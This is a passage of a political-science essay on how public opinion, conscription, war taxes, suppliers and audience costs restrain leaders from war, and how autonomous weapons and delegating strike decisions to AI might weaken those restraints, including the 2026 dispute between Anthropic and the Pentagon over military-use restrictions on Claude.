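Siroky's *Casualty Sensitivity in Wartime* compared the effects of believing that a war is right and believing that it is succeeding, using a telephone survey of 1,014 American adults on 27 March 2003, a week into the invasion of Iraq. About 60 percent thought the war was worth its human and other costs. Among people who considered the war wrong, those who thought the campaign was succeeding had 1.6 times the odds of saying it was worth the costs, compared with those who did not. Among people who did not think it was succeeding,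 those who considered the war right had about 15 times the odds of those who considered it wrong. If 20 percent of people with neither belief thought the war worth its costs, these ratios would imply about 29 percent among those who believed only that it was succeeding and 79 percent among those who believed only that it was right. Holding both beliefs raised the odds further.

The survey has two weaknesses as a test. People who already support a war have reason to call it just, so their support may explain the belief rather than result from it. And a poll taken in the first week cannot show how people react as deaths mount. But an experiment by Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, also suggests that morality affects support for war. People were less willing to attack a democracy than an otherwise identical autocracy, mainly because they saw the democracy as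 less threatening and the attack as more wrong. Expected costs explained much less of the difference.

Robots would reduce casualties directly and might raise or lower the chance of winning, but they would not make the reasons for a war more just. If voters care mostly about whether a war is just, automating the forces would remove less of the restraint voters place on war than Mueller's work suggests.

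### Wars that risk few of a country's own soldiers

Sauer and Schörnig (2012) argue in *Killer drones* that the motives that make democracies peaceful also draw them to unmanned weapons. Democracies want to limit military spending, avoid losing soldiers and respect the laws of war. These aims normally discourage fighting, but drones seem to serve all three, since they look cheaper than crewed aircraft, keep pilots out of danger, and can watch a target for hours before striking precisely. Leaders may therefore approve missions they would otherwise have refused. Sauer and Schörnig read Kant in the same way, arguing that his cautious citizens may no longer rule out war if it places little burden on them.

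Sauer and Schörnig expect this to matter most in wars of choice, such as humanitarian interventions. When a country is fighting for its survival, the public will tolerate heavy losses. In a war of choice, rising casualties without visible progress can force a government to stop before it has achieved its aims. Governments already try to avoid this by hiring contractors or combining air power with local ground forces, and Sauer and Schörnig see unmanned systems as the preferred solution.

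As evidence that drones attract democracies, Sauer and Schörnig count 34 countries that had medium or large drones in 2011, 24 of them democracies. Wealth could explain much of this, because most rich countries are democracies. Sauer and Schörnig reply that even the American defence budget has limits, and point out that in 2004 the US Army gave up an advanced helicopter, the Comanche, in favour of drones that were then technically inferior. Drones have since spread to more than 80 countries, so owning them no longer suggests that a country is a democracy.

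The protection may also be less complete than it looks. It can take as many as 170 people to operate and maintain a single Predator or Reaper drone and handle its images. An enemy who cannot reach a country's soldiers may also attack its civilians instead. Voters would then suffer the war's harm at home, and might blame their leader for it more than they would have for losses at the front.

Public support for drone strikes is easier to test than the behaviour of governments. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke ran survey experiments on Americans and reported that drones had "important but nuanced effects" on support for force. Such studies generally found that people were more willing to support drone attacks than attacks by ground troops, apparently because no soldier would die.

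But people who hear that the government has chosen drones may also infer things about the mission, such as that it is small or that the area is too dangerous for soldiers. To remove such clues, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the earlier design in three experiments but led participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and troops. Support for the attack then no longer differed between the drone and troop versions.

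This result weakens the claim that drones by themselves make the public more supportive of war. It is consistent with surveys in Germany, Italy and Poland, where people preferred drone strikes to conventional operations. Extra information about protecting soldiers did not significantly change their support, but moral arguments reduced it. However, all these respondents judged an attack before anyone had died in it. A drone war could start with no more support than any other war but keep that support for longer because fewer of the country's soldiers would die, though the experiments did not test this.

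Voters also consider what soldiers think. *Do Soldiers Get a Say* combined surveys with an experiment in France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. In all four countries, people supported an operation more if they believed the soldiers favoured it. They expected willing soldiers to fight better, and they disliked sending unwilling ones into danger. Robots cannot be unwilling to fight, so automation removes this reason for opposing a war.

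### When the enemy destroys a machine

The evidence so far concerns the decision to begin using force, but once a clash has begun, the absence of a crew can make it easier for a government to hold back. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents also differed in other ways, since the jet was a more valuable weapon and was Russia's second loss in two months.

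In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) used wargames to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard. Teams of national security professionals planned a response after an enemy shot down an American aircraft. Some teams had lost a drone and others a crewed plane, but the scenario was otherwise the same. He expected the loss of a drone to create less need to weaken the enemy or defend the country's reputation, and to cause less anger and desire for revenge.

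Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) described results from an early version of Lin-Greenberg's wargame. None of the four teams that lost a drone launched a military strike, although all thought some response was necessary. Two of the teams that lost a crewed aircraft sent troops into enemy territory to recover the wreckage and the crew's remains. According to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, which covers a later talk by Lin-Greenberg, every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

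The contrast is striking, but the number of teams was small. The players were officers and officials who did not face an election, so the games are better evidence about the inner circle than about voters. Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment on military officers, which supported his explanation.

A 2019 case suggests that presidents can reason in the same way. That June, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. MIT Political Science's *A new world of warcraft* recounts that the Trump administration announced it would not retaliate with lethal force because no Americans had died. Trump said that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". He had approved strikes but called them off at the last moment, after hearing that they might kill about 150 people. An automated system programmed to respond to any attack on an American aircraft would not have called off the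 strikes.

Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones also make confrontations more common, because leaders send them where they would not risk a pilot. Whether drones lead to more escalation overall depends on how many confrontations they cause and what share of those escalate. If crewed patrols cause 10 confrontations a year and one in five escalates, there are two escalations a year. If drones cause 30 confrontations a year and one in 20 escalates, there are 1.5 on average, but with 50 confrontations there are 2.5. Nobody has measured both rates well enough to say which case is closer to reality.

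### Public attitudes to military AI

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The table gives the average ratings for four of these uses in four of the countries.

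| | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Identifying targets for air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

In all nine countries, people gave the lowest ratings to the system that killed without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. Many of the same people strongly opposed such systems in principle. In the United Kingdom, agreement with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control averaged 6.13 out of 7.

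Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to people's average support for the six military uses of AI. The best predictor was whether they thought AI benefits society. Average support rose by 0.45 points for each extra point on that scale, and by 0.17 for each extra point on a scale of favourable attitudes to military force. Principled opposition did matter for the fully autonomous system, though much less than general enthusiasm for AI. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, perhaps because they feared that rival states would use it.

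Jungherr and colleagues conclude that public constraint will probably be selective, and strongest for fully autonomous lethal force. Voters might accept a system that recommended the strike in the strait but punish a government whose system carried it out. The survey supports this only indirectly. All six questions were about tasks within a war, not about letting a machine start one. The question about autonomous killing also described a defence system, which people may accept more readily than one that attacks. In the four countries in the table, between 23 and 33 percent of participants gave no rating for that system. Opinion is still unsettled, and a single disaster could change it quickly.

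### An unpopular war with Iran

The American war with Iran began without much of a rally in public support. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the first days of the bombing, only about one American in four approved of the strikes, fewer than disapproved. Trump continued the war anyway and restarted it in July, less than four months before the congressional elections. His party's heavy losses in November suggest that voters punished it for the war, as Trump partly acknowledged, but the prospect of such losses had not prevented the war.

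There are several possible reasons. Trump cannot run for president again, and research on term limits suggests that such leaders are more willing to risk conflict. He may also have expected a quick victory to win people over, which would fit the findings of Gelpi and his colleagues. Voters could not act before November, and then had to judge the war along with everything else the government had done.

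Israeli leaders faced a divided public too. In a poll reported in The Media Line's *Israelis Split on Joining a US-Led Strike on Iran, New Poll Finds*, only people who placed themselves fully on the right clearly favoured joining, with 62 percent in support. Centrist and left-leaning Israelis preferred not to attack unless Iran struck Israel first. A prime minister who depends on right-wing parties can go to war with his own supporters' backing even if the country is split. How much a leader fears voters therefore depends on which voters he needs, and in both countries that fear failed to prevent a war that people had weeks to debate. Because this restraint was already unreliable, its weakness cannot be blamed entirely on delegating decisions to AI.

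### How much of the restraint would survive

Unmanned forces and delegated decisions would affect public opinion at different stages of a war. If the ministers in the strait example debate for three weeks before sending an uncrewed fleet, voters have time to hear the case for war and reject it. The opposition can argue that the cause is unjust or that the plan will fail, and the ministers still have to worry about the next election. Later, voters would have fewer deaths on their own side to react to. They might still object to deaths on the other side, but only if journalists could get close enough to report them. The effect of moral arguments on support for drone strikes suggests that such objections are possible. Voters would also still pay for the war through taxes.

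A delegated strike with crewed ships has nearly the opposite effect. The system fires at 2:11 a.m., and the public wakes up to a country already at war. Even fast polling takes days. *Public Attitudes and Sentiments of the Israeli Public Amid the Iran Conflict* (Nir, Tal-Shir and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,057 Israelis on the third and fourth days of the war that began when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. By the time a similar poll could be taken after a strike in the strait, the neighbour may have struck back, and the deaths of more sailors may have rallied the public behind the government. A human leader who had to decide at 2:15 a.m. could not consult voters either, but could at least imagine how they would react.

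Voters could still punish the government afterwards. The Israeli public turned against Meir over a war that Egypt and Syria had started, so a prime minister might also be blamed for a war that a machine had started. Blame would be even harder to escape if the system only advised, since the prime minister would have given the order.

But with a pre-authorized system, the leader decides long before any war, when punishment seems remote. Suppose the system has a 2 percent chance each year of starting a war that would bring down the government. A prime minister with three years left in office faces about a 6 percent risk. Over 20 years the risk reaches about 33 percent, but most of it falls on the prime minister's successors. Approving the system probably would not end a career within months, as personally ordering a strike could, and in the meantime it might make the government look strong on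 defence.

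## Soldiers, taxes and the need for cooperation

A government needs more from its people than their votes. To reopen the strait with crewed ships, for example, the ministers would need reservists, merchant vessels, money and people's consent to serve.

These needs can restrain the ministers in three ways. Gathering the force takes time, perhaps several weeks, during which the neighbour can offer compensation or back down. The call-up also burdens families and employers who might otherwise have ignored the dispute, and who can now complain to their members of parliament. Finally, the call-up gives people a chance to refuse, which can stop an operation even if every minister supports it.

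In late October 1918, German admirals planned a last battle against the British fleet, although their government was already seeking an armistice. Crews on several battleships refused to sail, and the admirals called off the attack. The mutiny spread to Kiel and then across the country, and the Kaiser abdicated on 9 November.

Those sailors were refusing to die in a war that Germany had already lost. People are much less likely to refuse at the start of a war, especially if they think their country is under attack. In August 1914 the French authorities expected up to 13 percent of men to ignore the call-up, but only about 1.5 percent did.

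Autocrats worry about refusal too. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 mainly with professional soldiers, and President Putin waited until September to call up reservists. Several hundred thousand people then left the country, and the government later relied mostly on large payments to attract volunteers. The need for soldiers made the war more expensive and politically awkward but did not end it.

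### Conscription and war taxes

A draft could make a war more popular by signalling that the cause is important, or less popular by making more people fear having to fight. Horowitz and Levendusky (2011), in *Drafting Support for War*, tested this with a survey experiment on Americans and found that conscription reduced support for war because people were concerned for their own interests.

In an experiment about defending South Korea, *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War* found that bringing back the draft reduced support for war among Democrats but did not change it among Republicans. Democrats' support fell by less if the draft made the sacrifice more equal.

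Taxes have a similar effect. In survey experiments in the United States and Britain, published in 2017, Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps found that people supported a war less if taxes rather than borrowing would pay for it. This fits Kant's suspicion of war loans. But *Self-interest, partisanship, and the conditional influence of taxation on support for war* found that only broad taxes that weigh most on poorer people reduced support, not taxes on the wealthy. A government can therefore weaken this restraint by taxing the wealthy, or by borrowing and leaving the cost to later taxpayers. The United States, for example, cut taxes in May 2003, two months after it invaded Iraq.

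These experiments measured public opinion, which leaders may not act on. In a 2005 study of military disputes between 1950 and 1985, Joseph Vasquez found that democracies with conscript armies suffered fewer casualties than democracies with volunteer armies. He argued that leaders take more care with conscripts because conscripts' families have more political influence.

Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011) found nearly the opposite in *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*: volunteer armies suffer far fewer casualties than conscript ones. The two results may be compatible, because Horowitz and his colleagues studied wars, while most of the disputes in Vasquez's data never became wars. In a small dispute, a government can protect its conscripts by keeping them away from danger. It has less choice in a full-scale war, where volunteers' better training may matter more.

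Neither study tested whether conscription prevents conflicts from starting. *Drafting restraint* (Margulies, 2024) tested this with data on 177 states from 1816 to 2011 and found no sign that it does. For the United States in 2011, the estimated chance of starting a dispute involving force was 22 percent with a volunteer army and 24.5 percent with a conscript one, a difference well within the margin of error. Countries with larger armies relative to their population started more disputes.

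This is a serious problem for the idea that a draft restrains leaders, but it doesn't rule the idea out. States that face threats or plan to attack their neighbours tend to build large armies, which could hide a restraining effect. Many drafts also reach too few people to frighten a government. Denmark, for example, conscripts about 6.5 percent of the men in each age group, and during the Vietnam War more than 57 percent of eligible American men legally avoided serving.

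*No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) avoids the problem of comparing countries by comparing how members of Congress voted on conscription between 1917 and 1974. Members with a son of draft age were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription than similar members with a daughter of the same age. Members were also about 13 points more likely to support the draft in the year after their youngest son passed the age limit than in the year before.

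A child's sex is largely a matter of chance, so this is strong evidence that politicians decide differently when they bear part of the burden of war themselves, as the theory of political bias predicts. However, the same members were no less likely to vote with the hawks on measures unrelated to the draft, so they may have wanted to protect their sons without wanting to stop the war.

### July 1914

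The need to mobilize can also hurry leaders into war. If an army takes weeks to gather, a state that starts late may lose before it is ready. In 1914 the great powers of continental Europe had detailed railway timetables for moving millions of men. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could assemble its army, so once Russia mobilized, every day of negotiation seemed to make the German plan less likely to work.

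Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilization the next day, but cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II. On 30 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded the Tsar to order it again. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. That afternoon a misleading telegram from London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war, and the Kaiser told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The year before, his staff had stopped updating their separate plan for a war in the east.

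The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that these schedules trapped statesmen who had not wanted a general war. Marc Trachtenberg disagreed in a 1990 article, arguing that Sazonov and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, both understood that general mobilization would almost certainly mean war, and that the Russians chose it because they already thought war was unavoidable. Fritz Fischer put the main responsibility on German leaders, who in his account accepted the risk of a general war to make Germany a world power. If he was right, their decisions did more to cause the war than the timetables, which were mainly a means of carrying it out.

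The tsar's change of mind on 29 July is hard to reconcile with the idea that rulers could not interrupt the timetables, because he stopped the general mobilization and had to order it again himself. The head of the German army's railway section also insisted after the war that he could have sent most of the army east. But the plans did limit the rulers' choices. Russian generals warned the tsar that mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone would disrupt any later general mobilization, and Moltke offered the Kaiser only one way to begin a war.

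The ministers in the strait would be in a similar position if a machine gave them three plans for a strike and none for a protest. A preset rule would restrict them further. The tsar could cancel his order because the procedure needed his approval and he had an evening to reconsider. A system that fires within a minute of the hit needs no further approval and leaves nobody time to cancel. Software might help with the lack of alternative plans, though, since it could keep many more up to date than a railway staff could in 1914.

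Mobilization did little to help opponents of the war in 1914. Germany's Social Democrats held large peace demonstrations in late July, but on 4 August they voted for war loans. Russia's mobilization had allowed the German government to present the war as self-defence.

### What a delegated strike leaves in place

A government that delegates an escalation decision to an AI system still needs soldiers and money. The first strike uses missiles and a crew that the navy already has, so it requires no new cooperation, whether the system or the prime minister orders it. The need to raise troops and money therefore does little to restrain that strike, but it keeps most of its influence on a long war.

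But a delegated strike could make people more willing to cooperate. If the neighbour responds by sinking a ferry, reservists who would have refused to attack a foreign barracks may report willingly to defend their own coast. The government would then have the soldiers it needs without having persuaded them that the first strike was right.

### When machines replace the soldiers

Automating the forces affects mobilization cost much more directly. Riley Simmons-Edler and co-authors argued in a 2024 paper that replacing soldiers with machines makes attacking politically easier, so small conflicts become more likely, and some of these could grow into larger ones. With uncrewed battleships, a government might have been able to send its fleet out in 1918 even though the sailors refused to go.

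Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, also expects leaders to use force more often once they can do so without first mobilizing political support. He doubts that the losses in such wars would stay small, because he thinks fighting settles a dispute partly by showing how much each side is prepared to suffer. A state that risks only machines shows very little of this, and if it loses them it can build more instead of giving in. Each side therefore has a reason to look for targets whose loss would hurt the other more.

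Until now, enemy soldiers have often served that purpose. After a battle in Mogadishu in 1993 killed 18 Americans, President Clinton withdrew American forces from Somalia. A militia that faced only robots could not win this way. It would have to give in or attack something else, such as the stronger country's leaders, supply lines, allies or civilians. If both sides had robot armies, the winner of the first battle would want to destroy the factories that could replace the loser's machines. If the loser still refused to make peace, the winner would be tempted to attack people.

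Gartzke also expects automation to change which wars are fought. Some states that would certainly lose to a robot army will make concessions without fighting. Powerful states may use force in places that were not worth their soldiers' lives before. Gartzke wrote in earlier slides that such a shock should change where nations fight, or what they fight over, more than whether they fight. He thinks the wars would be longer and less decisive.

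Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, likewise doubts that robots could fight bloodless wars on people's behalf. He thinks people must still suffer for wars to end. Simmons-Edler and his co-authors worry mainly about how easily a war could start, while Scharre's main concern is how it would end. Both could be right, in which case wars that began with little sacrifice would still require a great deal of it before they ended.

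Nobody has fought a war without soldiers, so Gartzke's argument rests on theory and on comparisons with earlier wars. He cites the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War, which killed huge numbers of civilians after air forces had hoped to win with precise strikes. He argues that the atomic bombs finally changed Japan's plans, but historians disagree about how much they mattered compared with the Soviet Union's entry into the war. Bombing civilians has often failed to make a government surrender, but his prediction could still hold, because governments may attack civilians in the mistaken belief that it will work.

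The war in Ukraine supports only part of the argument. Both armies use huge numbers of drones, but the drones have made the front deadlier for soldiers instead of replacing them. Russia has also attacked Ukrainian cities and power stations throughout the war, even though it had plenty of soldiers to attack. Warring parties clearly have reasons for harming civilians besides a shortage of soldiers to target. Gartzke himself accepts that destroying machines may be enough to defeat a stronger state that cares little about the outcome.

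If Gartzke is right, fear of retaliation at home could replace some of the restraint that fear of losing soldiers now provides. Voters in the strait's parliamentary democracy might oppose sending robot boats if they expected missiles to hit their ports in return. That fear would protect a neighbour that has missiles but do little for a poor country that could not reach the attacker's cities. Retaliation could also make voters angry enough to demand a larger war.

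Gartzke also raises what he calls a highly speculative concern about domestic politics. Governments have given ordinary people power partly because they needed them as workers and soldiers, and because ruling them by force was expensive. Machines that can occupy a foreign city could also suppress protests in the capital. A government with such machines would have less to fear from people who refused to fight or pay taxes, and perhaps less reason to hold fair elections.

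### Munitions, factories and money

An automated force still uses up missiles, fuel and spare parts. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the American operations of 2026 had exposed "the insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks" and the limits of the country's defence industry.

More money does not solve this quickly. The committee complained that almost a year after Congress passed extra funding in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The administration had also asked for about $43 billion to start long-term contracts for critical munitions, but as a one-time payment. The committee objected that companies will not build new production lines without steady orders.

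Faster targeting brings on such a shortage sooner. Suppose a navy has 400 missiles, fires 20 a day and receives one new missile a day. Its stock lasts three weeks. If AI finds twice as many targets and the navy fires 40 a day, the stock lasts about ten days. Cheap drones would last longer because factories can make far more of them for the same money, but drones cannot do everything a large missile can.

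Shortages limit how long a war can last much more than they discourage leaders from starting one. A government that knows its missiles will run out may even prefer to strike hard at the beginning. A shortage also doesn't give anyone a say in whether the war is right. The Senate committee responded to the empty stocks by recommending more spending on munitions and drones. Once factories have refilled the stocks, the next government can fight for longer without asking for anything.

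Production still depends on people, and some of them can refuse. In May 1920 dockers in London refused to load the *Jolly George*, a ship due to carry arms to Poland for its war against Soviet Russia. Robots could take over much of the work in factories and ports too, but somebody would still own the factories and decide what to sell.

### Suppliers who can refuse

Militaries now buy AI from private companies, so those companies and their staff can refuse to work on it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the programme behind the targeting system that American forces later used against Iran. Google did not renew its contract, but other companies continued the work.

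In 2026 a supplier, the AI company Anthropic, itself refused to lift two restrictions on military use of its model Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

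On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise national security, and bar it from defence work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

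The Pentagon held that the government should decide how the military fights, and Hegseth told the company that no supplier would have a veto. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. By that account, the dispute was more about who sets the limits than about any planned use.

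Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. But the company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The courts have so far disagreed, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under one of them. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly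 restricted model might shut down during an operation. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

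A supplier's refusal differs from a soldier's. The sailors of 1918 knew which operation they were refusing to join, and their ships could not leave without them. Anthropic refused two kinds of use in advance. According to Lin's order, these restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the military used Claude. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular operation. The United States began bombing Iran the day after Hegseth's deadline.

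The government can also replace a supplier more easily than a whole fleet's crews. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other companies to choose from. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and that loss may discourage other companies from refusing. War can weaken a supplier's position further. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court cited the difficulty of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

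Some people would be glad that suppliers have so little power, since nobody elected them and their managers answer to investors. A supplier with a veto could block a war of self-defence that most voters supported. Others would reply that soldiers and taxpayers are not elected either, and that their ability to refuse is valuable because the government does not control it. Suppliers will lose even this limited influence if the military can build its own models or use ones that anybody can download and run without the maker's permission.

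## Audience costs

The restraints described so far deter a leader from going to war or make war difficult to carry out. Audience costs are the domestic punishment a leader faces for threatening to fight and then not fighting. If the prime minister in the strait example publicly demands that the neighbour remove its shore battery and lets the deadline pass, voters may punish the government for an empty threat. Fear of that punishment can discourage careless threats, but it can also stop a leader from backing down after a threat has failed.

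### A public threat as a signal

The standard model comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In it, two leaders dispute a prize, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate further. A leader who backs down loses the prize and also suffers a penalty at home, which grows as the public confrontation continues.

Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the model with a few symbols. The cost of war to a leader, after subtracting any expected gains, is *w*. The penalty for backing down grows by *c* each day, and *t* is the number of days since the crisis became public. A leader who expects the other side to hold out will fight rather than retreat when

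*c* × *t* > *w*

A leader who threatens war may be bluffing until the domestic penalty for backing down exceeds the harm the leader expects from war. After that, the leader prefers war to retreat. For example, if a prime minister's penalty grows from zero by 5 units a day and war would do 30 units of harm, the two are equal on day 6, and the prime minister prefers war from day 7.

In Fearon's model, each leader knows their own cost of war but can only guess their rival's. A private warning reveals little, because a leader who would never fight can send one as easily as a leader who would. A public threat is riskier for a bluffer, so fewer bluffers make one. Suppose the neighbour at first thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the prime minister would fight over the battery. If every prime minister who would fight makes the threat, but only a quarter of the others do, hearing it raises the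 neighbour's estimate to 63 percent. If half of those bluffers would back down in the first few days and this prime minister does not, the estimate rises to 77 percent.

A believable threat can prevent a war. If the neighbour would lose 20 by removing the battery and 40 in a war, then a 30 percent chance of war makes its expected loss from resisting 12, so it keeps the battery and risks war. At 63 percent, the expected loss is about 25, so it removes the battery and nobody fights. Fearon concluded that democracies, whose leaders face stronger domestic audiences, should signal their intentions more clearly than other states and be less likely to back down once a crisis begins. He thought this might reduce mistrust between democracies.

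### How the penalty can cause a war

Now suppose the neighbour's leaders have also made public promises. Their penalty for retreat grows by 4 a day, so from day 11, when it reaches 44, they would rather fight than give in. They wrongly believe that the prime minister's loss from war would be 60 instead of 30. If they were right, the prime minister would be willing to retreat until day 12, so they decide to wait. The table shows what the prime minister does under a weak and a strong penalty on day 11, when it becomes clear that the neighbour will not give in.

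| Growth of the prime minister's penalty | Penalty on day 11 | Cost of war | The prime minister's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a day | 22 | 30 | Backs down |
| 5 a day | 55 | 30 | Fights |

The value of the strait and the strength of the navies are the same in both cases. On the first day the prime minister would have given up the dispute rather than fight, but under the stronger penalty the prime minister would no longer do so by day 11. Snyder and Borghard (2011) point out in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that this danger is part of Fearon's own argument. If one side locks itself in and the other sees it in time, the other gives way, but if both lock themselves in before either has learned how determined the other is, they can end up fighting over something that neither thought worth a war.

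In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck used two large survey experiments to measure a president's approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. They found that the penalty for backing down can grow so large that a president would prefer a war the country will not win. The crises were imaginary, but the lock-in that Fearon's model predicts is at least consistent with how voters say they would react.

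A stronger audience does not always help the side that has it. Özyurt changed one assumption, so that each side believes from the start that the other might be a leader who will never back down. Suppose the prize is worth 50 to each side, each thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is that stubborn, and the penalty for backing down grows by 5 a day for a democracy and 2 a day for its rival. If each side would lose 100 in a war, Özyurt's formulas give a 40 percent chance that the rival concedes immediately, as Fearon would expect. If each would lose 250, the democracy has a 48 percent chance of conceding immediately and the rival has none.

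The reversal happens because a very costly war delays the lock-in, from day 20 to day 50 for the democracy. Until then, each side depends on its reputation for stubbornness. In this model, a bluffing rival gives up more quickly than a bluffing democracy, so a rival that holds out convinces its opponent faster.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated audience costs separately for each country instead of assuming that democracies have higher ones. They found that raising one country's audience costs encourages it to start disputes, because it can then stand firm and make its opponent back down. But they also estimated that higher audience costs worldwide would lead to more peace. So if delegation to AI weakened audience costs, wars could become more or less frequent, depending partly on whether it weakened them in one country or in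 many.

### What the experiments found

Historical records are a poor guide to how voters punish empty threats, because leaders who expect severe punishment avoid making such threats, so the harshest reactions are rarely observed. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) uses survey experiments to avoid this problem. In the main experiment, 1,127 American adults read about a country that invades its neighbour. The invader wins in both versions of the story, but in one the president stays out of the crisis, and in the other he threatens to use force and then does nothing.

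Thirty-three percent of those who read that the president stayed out disapproved of how he had handled the crisis, compared with 49 percent of those who read that he made an empty threat. The empty threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points, even though the result abroad was identical. Tomz also found that this audience cost rises with the level of escalation, so a president who moves troops before retreating loses more approval than one who only makes verbal threats.

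Audience costs can influence a leader only if the leader expects them. For *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (2009), Tomz and three students interviewed 75 British members of parliament and gave 47 of them almost the same story, but about a British prime minister. Of those who read that the prime minister had made an empty threat, 59 percent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who read that he had stayed out. Because the sample was small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 66 points, but even 19 points would be substantial.

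The members were less sure that democratic leaders risk more than dictators by backing down. Forty-six percent said a democratic leader was more likely to lose power afterward, 32 percent said a dictator was, and 22 percent saw no difference. Some thought a dictator who retreats would lose the image of strength that keeps rivals away, and others pointed out that a dictator who falls may be killed. These answers agree with Weeks's work on autocracies in which elites can remove the leader.

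The 16 points in the American experiment may combine disapproval of a president for breaking his word with disapproval of him for threatening war at all. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, ran an experiment to separate the two. Separating them requires a third story, in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. If, hypothetically, 40 percent disapproved of that president, then 7 of the 16 points would be punishment for threatening war and the other 9 for breaking his word.

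Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that what people object to varies a great deal with a leader's constituency, with hawks minding the broken promise more and doves the threat. This matters for Fearon's theory because only the punishment for inconsistency makes a threat believable. A voter who is angry about the threat gives the leader no reason to carry it out, and may be angrier still if the leader does.

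Leaders can avoid some of the punishment by explaining why they backed down. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) found that Americans punished a president less if he justified the retreat with new information. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy and colleagues, 2015), which included leaders who break a promise to stay out of a conflict, also found that new information softens the reaction. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) found that both Donald Trump and Barack Obama could reduce the punishment for retreating by arguing that it served America's interests. The punishment in a real crisis therefore depends on what the leader can say afterwards, which the simplest version of Fearon's model leaves out.

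### Do real crises work this way?

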